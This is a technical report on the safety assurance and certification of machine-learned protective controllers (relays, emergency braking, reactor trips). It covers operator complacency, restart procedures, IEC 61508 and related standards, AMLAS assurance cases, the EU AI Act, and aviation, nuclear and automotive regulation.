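Auto GCAS has a good operating record. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that between 1992 and 2004 the US Air Force had 34 F-16 accidents in which controlled aircraft flew into the ground, or about 2.6 a year, with 24 deaths. The FAA VAIL project reports no such accidents in the more than eight years after Auto GCAS was installed, when the old rate would have produced about 21. It gives no flying hours, so the comparison is rough. Individual flights also provide direct evidence. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the fourth confirmed save, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

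Auto GCAS and ATG's car both withheld action to avoid false alarms. Auto GCAS does so only until a collision is imminent, then acts with full authority whether or not the pilot responds. ATG's software withheld action after it had detected an imminent collision, and left the response to the operator. An owner of a learned controller can copy the Auto GCAS priorities only in part. Auto GCAS can calculate from flight mechanics and a terrain map whether a climb is necessary, while engineers often install a classifier because they have no such calculation. Also, the pilot can usually still fly the aircraft when Auto GCAS inhibits itself, but a relay that inhibits itself needs another relay as backup.

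### False alarms, misses and complacency

Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, assuming that all is well when it doesn't. Frequent false alarms mainly weaken compliance, while frequent misses mainly weaken reliance and make people check the plant for themselves. After a learned protective controller trips, operators with low compliance may assume the trip was spurious and restart before it is safe. Excessive reliance is dangerous when the controller fails to trip when it should, because nobody else is watching the plant.

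It is hard to keep operators from relying on a system that works well. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting automation failures when those failures are rare. It also cites evidence of complacency from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aircraft accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship, and it found overreliance on automation in fatal and non-fatal crashes of partly automated cars in Florida and California. This evidence shows the direction of the effect, but the NTSB reports no effect sizes that an auditor could use in a PFD calculation.

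Improving a controller can reduce missed demands by less than expected if its operators grow complacent and catch a smaller share of its misses. Suppose a controller misses 1% of demands and its operators catch 80% of those misses, so 0.2% of demands are missed by both. Engineers then reduce the controller's miss rate to 0.1%, but the operators now catch only 20% of the misses, so both miss 0.08% of demands. The combined miss rate has fallen by a factor of only 2.5, despite a tenfold reduction in the controller's own.

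Conditions at ATG favored complacency. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. ATG had removed the second operator from each car about five months before the crash. After the crash, it restored the second operator and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also stopped suppressing emergency braking and reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum speed of 25 mph, though that result may not hold at 45 mph.

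### Human review in grid control rooms

Grid organisations mostly describe machine learning as a way to advise people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, presents it as decision support that gives operators real-time recommendations. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), from a US national laboratory, also keeps human expertise "in the loop". In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dziho, of the regional reliability body Texas RE, calls AI a tool that does not replace engineers or operators. He recommends having people review its output and adopting it within the existing standards of NERC, the North American grid reliability organisation.

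In one account of real-time use, new data arrive, the model makes a prediction, an operator reviews it, and somebody decides. This works for a forecast of tomorrow's demand, but not for a relay that has to trip within 40 ms. An owner who puts a learned model in the trip circuit can't rely on the assurance that human review gives an advisory system, even if both use the same model. An auditor should not count an operator as a safeguard if the operator has no time to act.

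Even where operators have time, they need accurate information about the model's errors. In a small demonstration by Dziho, based on one static calculation of a distribution network, a classifier predicts which points are at risk of abnormal voltage. It found 16 of the 21 points at risk and wrongly flagged 2 of the 24 normal ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 88.9%, but his slide labels this figure the "false alarm rate". The actual false alarm rate, the share of normal points wrongly flagged, was 8.3%. An operator who took the label literally would think most alarms were false and might ignore them.

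Long reliance on a model may also leave operators less able to run the plant without it. Stewart and colleagues warn that AI could condition people not to understand the grid it depends on. If manual operation is the fallback for a failed controller, as they suggest for some uses, operators have to practise it with the controller switched off.

### After a trip

A reset clears the controller's trip signal, and a restart puts the plant back into operation. Separating the two lets an operator restore the controller's protection without re-energising damaged equipment. Before a reset erases anything, the system should save the records engineers need to reproduce the trip decision.

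What an operator should assume after a trip depends on the share of trips that are real. At its target rates, the hypothetical transformer has 0.1 real trips and 0.05 spurious trips a year, so an operator who restarted it without inspection would energise a faulty transformer two times out of three. On a machine with one real trip and 19 spurious ones a year, 95% of trips would be spurious. Operators would probably get into the habit of restarting without inspection, and once a year they would restart into a real hazard. The evidence required for a restart should therefore be fixed in advance and include a check of the sensors and a measurement of the hazard that the classifier doesn't use. If either is missing or suggests a fault, the decision should pass to a protection engineer who is not responsible for production.

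Earlier in the trip, the operator in Tempe took over from the automated system and re-engaged it ten seconds later. That may have been harmless if the reason for taking over was obvious, such as reaching the edge of the mapped route. After a sensor fault, ten seconds would be far too short to find out what had gone wrong.

Some plants restart automatically after a trip. Many faults on overhead lines, for example, disappear once the line is dead, so utilities let breakers reclose a set number of times before they lock out and wait for a person. With a learned controller, a second trip does little to confirm a hazard, because a frozen classifier that receives the same misleading signal will make the same mistake again. A limit on consecutive restarts is not enough if each successful restart resets the count. A controller that tripped once an hour would never reach a limit of three, so designers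 should limit restarts per day as well.

### Checks an auditor can run

Records and exercises give better evidence about operators than written procedures do. ATG banned phones and had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, in less than a year they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule. An auditor can make four checks:

- **Unannounced drills.** In a simulator, the auditor makes the controller miss a demand and measures how often, and how soon, operators notice and act. If the owner claims that operators catch 90% of missed trips, 29 successful drills without a failure would support the claim at 95% confidence. The drills should involve different crews and occur among long periods of normal running, because people who expect a failure watch more closely.
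- **Inhibit logs.** The auditor adds up the inhibited hours and compares the total with the PFD target. A cluster of inhibits after spurious trips suggests that operators have lost patience with the controller. The log should also match the recorded state of the trip circuit, since staff can disconnect a wire without logging it.
- **Time to diagnose a trip.** Operators receive recordings of past trips with known causes, including failed sensors, and the auditor measures how long they take and how often they are right. If crews need 20 minutes to find the cause but the plant's records show restarts after five, they are restarting without knowing it.
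- **Time to intervene.** For every hazard in which the owner counts on a person to act, the auditor compares the time from the first alert to the last useful action with the slowest responses in the drills, not the average.

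## Certification under general safety standards and European law

Many owners also need an outside assessor to certify a protective function before they can rely on it. In industry, the assessor usually works from IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it, such as IEC 61511 for process plants. These standards assume that programmers write software to a specification. A trained classifier doesn't fit that assumption, and the standards committees are still working out how to assess one.

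### How IEC 61508 certifies software

IEC 61508 treats software faults as systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause and will recur until someone changes the design or the way of working. Assessors therefore don't normally estimate how often software will fail. They check whether its developers worked rigorously enough to keep faults out. The main steps are much the same in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the voting draft of the next edition's software part:

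1. A hazard analysis identifies the safety function and the SIL it needs.
2. Developers write the software's safety requirements and plan how to validate them.
3. They design the software and write the code, recording which requirement each part serves.
4. They test each module, then the assembled software, then the software on its hardware.
5. They check the finished system against the requirements.
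6. An independent assessor judges whether the function has reached its SIL.

The standard also grades how strongly it recommends each technique at each level. It recommends tests that exercise every branch of the code at SIL 1 and 2, and highly recommends them at SIL 3 and 4. Developers must justify leaving out a highly recommended technique. At SIL 1 the assessor only has to be someone other than the developers, but at SIL 4 the assessor must belong to a separate organisation.

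The chain from requirement to code to test is easy to follow for an overcurrent relay. If the requirement is to trip when the current stays above 2,000 amperes for 100 ms, a reviewer can find the line of code that makes the comparison and the test that exercises it.

### Where a trained model breaks the chain

Developers of a neural network turn the requirement to trip on an internal fault into a data set, a training program and a file of weights, in which no individual weight corresponds to a particular requirement. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) suggests treating the training data, and even the model's structure and parameters, as detailed requirements. That gives the reviewer something to trace, but each labelled example specifies the right decision for only one input. A reviewer may notice that a written specification omits high-resistance faults, but the same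 gap is much harder to see in several thousand waveforms.

Code coverage is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested. The program that runs a network consists largely of loops that multiply and add, so a handful of test windows may exercise every branch. The developer could then report full coverage while knowing almost nothing about how the network responds to other inputs.

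The standard also covers software used in development, according to the draft scope in *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* from the British standards body BSI. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence about the training program as well as the finished model. Training bugs can be harder to notice than compiler bugs, which often make a program fail visibly, because they may only produce a slightly worse classifier.

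The assessor can still certify the rest of the channel in the usual way, including the input checks, the trip logic and the watchdog.

### Artificial intelligence in the current edition

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, treats artificial intelligence mainly as a way to correct faults. Its software part lists this technique as "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4, according to *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020). At SIL 1 it is "neither recommended nor not recommended", according to *AI at work* (2021).

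Braband and Schäbe, who work for a railway manufacturer and an assessment body, think the entry concerns a control system that uses AI to repair itself after a fault, which would make its behaviour unpredictable. On this reading, the entry does not ban learned controllers in general, because a classifier that performs the safety function is an intended feature of the system, not a reaction to a fault. This is consistent with the standard's own description, which covers fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision. Even if they are right, the 2010 edition has no method for assessing a trained model.

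### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), offers a way to classify the cases. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance and nobody can certify a product against it. The first axis of the classification is the usage level, which describes the AI's role. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
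|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A classifier that opens a breaker |
| A2 | Works inside the system but cannot make its decisions automatically | A diagnostic check on a relay's sensors |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates trip logic |
| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automated decision-making | A tool that suggests test cases |
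| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A forecast that lets operators act before a trip is needed |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A display on a separate computer |

A learned protective controller belongs at level A1. If the classifier runs in parallel with a relay that meets the failure target on its own, an owner might argue for level C, which includes techniques that clearly reduce risk further and whose failure isn't critical. That argument would fail if a spurious trip could hurt someone.

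The second axis is the technology class. Developers can build and review a class I model with existing functional safety standards. A class II model also needs additional methods, which are available. For class III, no adequate set of methods is yet known. The class depends on the application as well as the algorithm. ISO/IEC consider it easier to show that a model is compatible with safety requirements when a known scientific relationship connects its inputs to its outputs. A short decision tree based on fault physics might therefore qualify as class I, while a deep network that takes raw waveforms as input is unlikely to.

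The pair determines what the developer has to do:

- At any usage level, a class I model can follow the existing standards.
- At levels A to C, a class II model also needs properties chosen for the application, such as robustness or transparency, with methods and acceptance criteria for each.
- At levels A to C, a class III model has no recognised route to acceptance.
- At level D, existing measures are enough for any class, provided that the separation is sound.

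Level D is attractive because it avoids most of the work. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin claim it for an advisory system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. Operators would see the forecast, while a conventional controller would close the valves once hydrogen reached its flammability limit. They tested the models on recordings of releases in an experimental channel, not aboard a ship.

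The separation protects the emergency shutdown from a faulty model, but the level D classification is still doubtful. The system is meant to let operators act early and avoid the shutdown, which changes how often the plant needs it. ISO/IEC give a change in demand rate as an example of level C. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) points out that IEC 61508 can also apply to decision-support tools whose errors may affect safety. Before accepting level D for any advisory system, an auditor should check what operators would do if the forecast wrongly showed no danger.

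### The next edition and TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 brings these classes into the main standard. The 2025 draft scope of Part 1, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, covers class I algorithms, and class II algorithms if developers also meet the requirements of a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft scope excludes class III. The corresponding passage for Part 3 mentions all three classes, but its wording is garbled, so Part 1 is the better guide.

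IEC (2026) describes the change to Part 1 as a clarification of scope, with references to external guidance. The new edition therefore specifies which models it covers but leaves most of the method to other documents. IEC's project pages list 13 November 2026 as the closing date for the vote on Parts 1 and 3. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), and the 2010 edition remains current until then.

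TS 22440 is the successor to TR 5469 and has three parts: requirements, guidance and application examples. All three cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing them, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. ISO and IEC registered the first two parts as projects in May 2024, and the comment period on the committee draft of part 3 closed in April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as a committee draft in October 2026, and none of the parts appears to have been published.

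The timing matters most for class II models. If the third edition is published before the specification is finished, it will refer their developers to draft requirements. An owner who needs a certificate before those requirements are final will have to agree a method with the assessor case by case. Even the finished specification may not settle the hardest question, which is how much statistical testing is enough. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultancy's article, notes that nobody has settled this and doubts that the subject is mature.

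### Whether a learned model should hold a SIL

Braband and Schäbe argue that a learned system can need a safety integrity level (SIL) like any other system. Hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, so the consequences of failure determine the SIL regardless of the technology inside. Because a trained model makes errors with some probability, they would give the model part of the budget for random dangerous failures. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* likewise assigns a SIL to the learned component once engineers have fixed the architecture.

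*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes minimum probabilities that a component performs correctly, taken from a specification for safety sensors. At SIL 3, the minimum would be 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

The case against starts from the standard's definitions. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains that a SIL specifies the requirements of a safety function. A classifier is only one part of such a function. The draft of Part 1 allows developers to apply the standard to a part but does not give that part a final SIL. The draft also extends the SIL concept to the hardware that runs a class I, II or III model, but does not mention the model itself. For software, IEC 61508 uses a separate grade called systematic capability, which reflects how well the developers guarded against systematic faults. It is not obvious how a model that existing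 techniques cannot fully assess could qualify for that grade.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a model's errors are random. Braband and Schäbe treat them as random because the model is statistical. But a frozen classifier normally repeats a miss whenever the same fault recurs, which matches the definition of a systematic failure. Its miss rate depends only on the mix of faults at a particular plant.

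Estimates of very low error rates also depend heavily on the assumed distribution. Braband and Schäbe illustrate their method with two groups of normally distributed measurements and acknowledge that a real application would have to justify this assumption. Suppose a classifier's scores for real faults have mean m and standard deviation s. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold of m − 5.45s gives a miss probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. A Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation produces extreme values more often and gives a miss probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 9,000 times as high. No test of practical size could distinguish the two distributions that far from the mean.

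A long service record would avoid the assumption. Braband and Schäbe cite three million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. By the 3/r rule, those records support failure rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ per hour, which are at the strict end of the SIL 1 band but only the lenient end of the SIL 4 band. A single controller would take 342 years to run even three million hours, and they concede that such records are hard to accumulate.

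It is more defensible to assign the safety integrity level (SIL) to the complete safety function and count the classifier's measured misses against the function's failure target. Owners have reason to be wary of a model sold by itself as "SIL 2", because the supplier cannot know which faults the buyer's plant will produce.

### The assurance case

Without a complete set of prescribed techniques, the developer has to argue directly that the controller is safe. An assurance case sets out that argument and links each claim to its evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for building such a case. The method, developed at the University of York, is mainly intended for models that learn from labelled data before deployment, so it suits a frozen classifier.

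AMLAS has six stages:

1. Define the model's role and the safety requirements that the system places on it.
2. Turn those into requirements that developers can test on a model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and record the choices made.
5. Verify the model against its requirements.
6. Install it and test it within the complete system.

Developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails. If verification reveals missed faults, for instance, they may need new data or a different requirement. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole process to a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, and counts 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

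In the second stage, developers have to translate the system requirement into a requirement for the model. For example, "disconnect the transformer soon after an internal fault" might become "the score must exceed the threshold in three successive windows within 20 ms of the fault's start". If the translation is wrong, a model can meet its requirement and still fail to protect the transformer.

The top claim in AMLAS is that the model satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly assume that those requirements are correct and leave the proof to the wider system's safety case. An auditor should check that the safety case contains that proof.

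A short argument for the hypothetical transformer could support the claim that, in service, the classifier misses at most one internal fault in 2,000. The argument would use the combination of proof and testing worked out earlier for that target.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| One miss in 2,000 is strict enough | Hazard analysis based on one fault in ten years | Faults become more frequent as the transformer ages |
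| The classifier trips on every fault in a stated region | Formal proof | The proof covers full windows, but waiting for one makes the trip too late |
| At most 1% of faults lie outside the region | 368 recorded faults, all inside it | The recorders saved only faults that the old relay detected |
| The classifier misses at most 5% of faults outside the region | 72 simulated faults, all detected | The simulator produces easier faults than the plant does |
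| The installed controller behaves like the tested one | Matching model files and hardware-in-the-loop tests | A restart loads an older model |

If every step holds, the classifier misses at most 1% × 5%, or 0.05%, of faults. The last column lists what *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls "argument defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite its evidence. The report's project held workshops with defence staff and outside experts to look for them. Developers may overlook weaknesses in their own argument, so an auditor should bring in people who did not write it.

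A single defeater, such as the discovery that the recorders missed a tenth of all faults, can overturn the claim. Those missed faults might all lie outside the proven region, so the share outside could be as high as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%. If the classifier misses up to 5% of the faults there, it could miss 0.55% of all faults, eleven times the limit. To restore the claim at the same confidence, testers would have to show that the classifier catches about 800 simulated faults from outside the region without a miss, instead of 72. Those simulations would also have to resemble faults that nobody recorded, which is probably harder.

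### When the AI Act applies

European law adds duties that do not depend on a SIL. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, and it can treat a learned protective controller as one on either of two grounds:

- **Critical infrastructure.** The Act lists safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its preamble describes these as components that protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. A classifier that trips a grid transformer seems to fit.
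- **Products.** A safety component of a product is high-risk if the product falls under EU safety laws named in the Act and those laws require a third party to assess it.

The provider of a high-risk system must design it to log events automatically, and both provider and user must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A log that records only trips would be little help in investigating missed trips, so the owner should specify which signals and scores to log.

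People must also be able to oversee the system in a way that suits its risks and autonomy. The Act mentions the ability to override its output and to stop it safely. If a controller acts too fast to override, people have to oversee it mostly by arming it, inhibiting it and reviewing its trips. Stopping the controller safely also requires either a backup that takes over or shutting down the plant at the same time.

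The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and obliges the provider to declare the accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use, but it sets no maximum rate of missed or spurious trips. A provider might comply by declaring a high AUC-ROC, so the buyer's contract should require figures for missed trips per demand and spurious trips per year.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for critical infrastructure and August 2027 for products. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

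Developers who follow European standards that the EU has formally recognised for the AI Act can presume they meet the legal requirements those standards cover. Many of the standards intended for this role were unfinished in August 2025, when *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) listed one on system logging as still being drafted. IEC 61508 has no such status under EU product law, though *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* notes that compliance with it can support a manufacturer's declaration of conformity.

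### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027, before the AI Act's postponed duties. It covers a conveyor's emergency stop, for example, but excludes high-voltage switchgear and transformers. Its strictest category includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. The manufacturer cannot certify these alone and must involve a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. For critical infrastructure, by contrast, the AI Act lets the provider carry out the assessment itself.

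The Regulation also requires such machinery to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. It doesn't define "self-evolving", which could mean only models that go on learning in service, excluding a frozen classifier, or any safety function whose behaviour came from training. The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but the broader one better fits the concern about opaque models that depend on data. A manufacturer who wrongly adopts the narrow reading would have sold machines without a compulsory assessment, so it is safer to consult a notified body before fixing the design.

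The Omnibus may also affect how the AI Act and machinery law overlap. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act named machinery law among the product laws that can make a safety component high-risk. Manufacturers should check the amended text before deciding whether a learned safety component must meet both laws' requirements.

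## Certification in aviation, nuclear power, vehicles, medicine and power grids

Many sectors have their own regulators and standards, which they use in place of IEC 61508. These regulators require such different evidence that a classifier acceptable in one sector may have no route to approval in another.

### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment in the EU. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI, based on how involved a person remains. The examples in the table are illustrative.

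| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Software that sorts engine data for later study |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | A display that recommends an airport to divert to |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A system that flies the diversion while the pilot watches |
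| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | An uncrewed aircraft that avoids others by itself |

A learned protective controller belongs at Level 2 if someone can oversee its trips and at Level 3 otherwise. EASA warns that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operation. A pilot can hardly oversee an automatic recovery that is over in two seconds, so an auditor should treat that function as Level 3.

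EASA has not yet proposed rules for Level 3. In November 2025 it published a draft rule for comment, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The draft covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be and prevents safety-related models from learning continuously. A frozen classifier would meet the restriction on learning but might exceed the limit on criticality.

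The draft is also generic. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply it to the regulations for each branch of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025).

Level 3 has only draft guidance. EASA (2026) released the proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. Issue 03 extends the guidance to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. EASA calls the paper a "vector of exploration", so a manufacturer can use it to plan a project but not to claim compliance with a rule.

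Until the rules are final, EASA deals with neural networks through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the existing rules didn't foresee. EASA issued *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) after applicants proposed building deep neural networks into systems they wanted certified. It requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper, which covered only Level 1. According to its AI roadmap, EASA was already applying the concept papers to certification projects in this way, for systems that support pilots and air traffic controllers. EASA does not appear to have announced approving a learned model that acts on an aircraft without human review.

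### Learning assurance

Like IEC 61508, aviation standards normally rely on tracing code back to requirements. For trained models, EASA replaces part of that tracing with learning assurance, a documented process whose steps largely match the AMLAS stages, from requirements and data to training and verification. It also includes a second verification after developers convert the model into the form that will run on the aircraft's hardware.

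The second verification is especially useful for auditing a protective controller, because a network compressed for a small processor may miss faults that the original detected, and test results for the original would not show this.

EASA also asks for proportionate effort. A software tool needs qualification, a formal demonstration of fitness for purpose, if people rely on its output unchecked, but it may not if someone fully and independently checks the output. A program that labels fault recordings would therefore need qualification if no engineer reviewed the labels, because a labelling error could enter both the training data and the test data.

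### ED-324 and its limit on criticality

The industry standard ED-324, known to American engineers as ARP6983, should supply a detailed method. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019 to write it and related documents. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) outlines a draft limited to supervised learning (training on labelled examples) that is completed before the model enters service, which is how most protective classifiers are trained.

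The draft also excludes functions whose failure could have the most serious effects. Aviation engineers assign each function a development assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The first issue of ED-324 covers nothing more critical than DAL C. At that level, a failure may noticeably reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload, but it shouldn't cause deaths. The committee says it set the limit to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

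DAL C is also near the limit of what testing can show. On large aeroplanes, failures of this severity should occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/r rule, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could accumulate those hours in one year of shadow operation. The next level up is 100 times stricter, so the same fleet would need 100 years to demonstrate it.

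A learned version of Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighters up before they hit the ground, would probably fall outside the standard because an unnecessary pull-up at low altitude could injure or kill people on board. The designer might bring the classifier back within DAL C by adding a conventional monitor that limits each manoeuvre to a harmless range, but the safety assessment would then have to show that the monitor works.

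The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors. These principles are consistent only if "correct" means that the model stays within its permitted error rates. A classifier that misses one fault in 2,000 can then be correct, but only if the requirement is right and the test is large enough to check that the model meets it.

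In August 2025, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A report of use cases, which developers will need in order to see how the method works in practice, has a target of June 2027.

Manufacturers can't assume that evidence prepared for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will satisfy the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the two agencies' policies and verification methods as complementary but different at present. It recommends formal harmonisation or, where necessary, a practical way for the two approaches to coexist.

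### Nuclear power

A national regulator licenses each reactor and reviews its protection system. The rules already expect the reactor to shut itself down without human review. The US design criteria, for example, require a protection system that starts automatically, keeps working after any single failure and goes to a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power. The obstacle for a learned controller is showing that the model can be trusted to decide when to shut down.

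In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper discusses system architecture, human factors, management over the system's life and the safety case. It offers principles and does not create requirements, so a licensee can't obtain approval by following it. It sets no maximum miss rate or minimum number of tests.

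The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) outlined a scale of AI autonomy in its 2023 AI strategic plan. At the lower levels, AI informs or assists human decisions. At Level 3 the machine decides under human supervision, and at Level 4 it decides with no human intervention. A machine-learned controller that trips a reactor would be at Level 4, because nobody reviews a trip before the control rods drop. The scale helps the NRC prepare for these uses, but it doesn't authorize developers to use AI at any level.

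The existing rules for digital protection are already hard for trained models to meet, because redundant channels that run the same model can all miss the same event. US applicants generally have to show that the plant could cope with a common software failure that disables every channel. The natural backup for a learned trip is a conventional trip based on a different measurement, such as pressure instead of neutron flux. But if the conventional trip can meet the target alone, the learned one adds little except extra spurious trips.

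Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a two-part case for computer-based safety systems. One part shows that the developers worked to a high standard, and the other consists of independent checks, which can include statistical testing. A target of 10⁻³ failures per demand, like the one for Sizewell B's primary protection system, would require 2,995 representative demands without a failure for 95% confidence. The two-part case suits a trained classifier fairly well because the tester needs no access to the weights. The main difficulty would be obtaining representative demands, since operating reactors provide few real ones.

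No regulator appears to have approved a learned model to shut down a power reactor. Fusion laboratories have gone further, partly because their disruption predictors mainly protect an expensive machine rather than the public. A laboratory can largely decide for itself how many damaged components or lost experiments to accept.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an imminent collision and brakes if the driver hasn't. It is the most widespread protective function that often uses trained models, usually to recognise vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reports in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that about 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 for the US market had some form of AEB. NHTSA also cites an industry-funded institute's estimate that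 AEB reduces front-to-rear crashes by 50%.

In the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can test them afterwards and order recalls. The EU requires an authority to approve each type of car before sale. FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, applies to the whole vehicle regardless of how its software reaches a decision, so a system that uses a camera and a neural network has to pass the same tests as one that uses radar and fixed rules.

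Most of the tests in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* check for missed trips. A car must stop without touching a stationary car ahead from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h when the driver does nothing, and between 70 and 100 km/h when the driver brakes to some extent. Other tests use a slower car, a braking car and pedestrian mannequins. The standard has no allowance for failed runs, so contact in any run is a failure to comply.

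The no-contact rule becomes much harder to meet as speed rises. For a car travelling at speed v that can brake at a constant rate a, the latest moment to begin braking is this long before it would reach the obstacle:

t = v / 2a

To avoid hitting a stationary object, a car that brakes at 0.9 g (0.9 times the acceleration due to gravity) must start braking 0.63 seconds before it would reach the object at 40 km/h and 1.26 seconds before at 80 km/h, plus the time the brakes need to build up pressure. The faster car must decide about twice as early and from much farther away, when the object is smaller in the image and may still move aside. A carmaker can meet the requirement by lowering the threshold for braking, but this makes false braking more likely.

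### False braking and the 2029 deadline

4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* describes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it drives between two vehicles standing outside its path. The car fails if its automatic braking adds at least 0.25 g of deceleration to what the driver's own braking would produce, so it can brake needlessly just below that limit and still pass. One second of braking at the limit would slow the car by about 9 km/h.

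These tests cover two known causes of false alarms but provide almost no information about how often false braking happens on the road. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes falsely no more than once in 100,000 km, a tester would need to drive it 300,000 km in varied conditions without a false activation. NHTSA considered two alternatives, requiring manufacturers to document that they had followed a process standard and requiring them to store data, but its standard retains the track tests.

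The permitted test conditions also exclude some likely causes of false braking. The road must be dry, with no precipitation, no overhead structures and no unspecified objects within 7.4 metres of the car's path. Truck drivers have reported false braking caused by overpass shadows and by guardrails on curves, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. In 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle, and some of those trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. FMVSS 127 covers only light vehicles, but cars could encounter the same shadows.

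The standard is stricter about switching the function off than many industrial plants are. The maker may not provide a control that disables the system, except in a few cases such as police vehicles and towing. Except for a few settings, the system returns to its default mode each time the driver starts the car, so a driver tired of false braking can't leave it off for months, as a plant operator might. The system must also continuously check itself for malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, and warn the driver if it can no longer meet the requirements.

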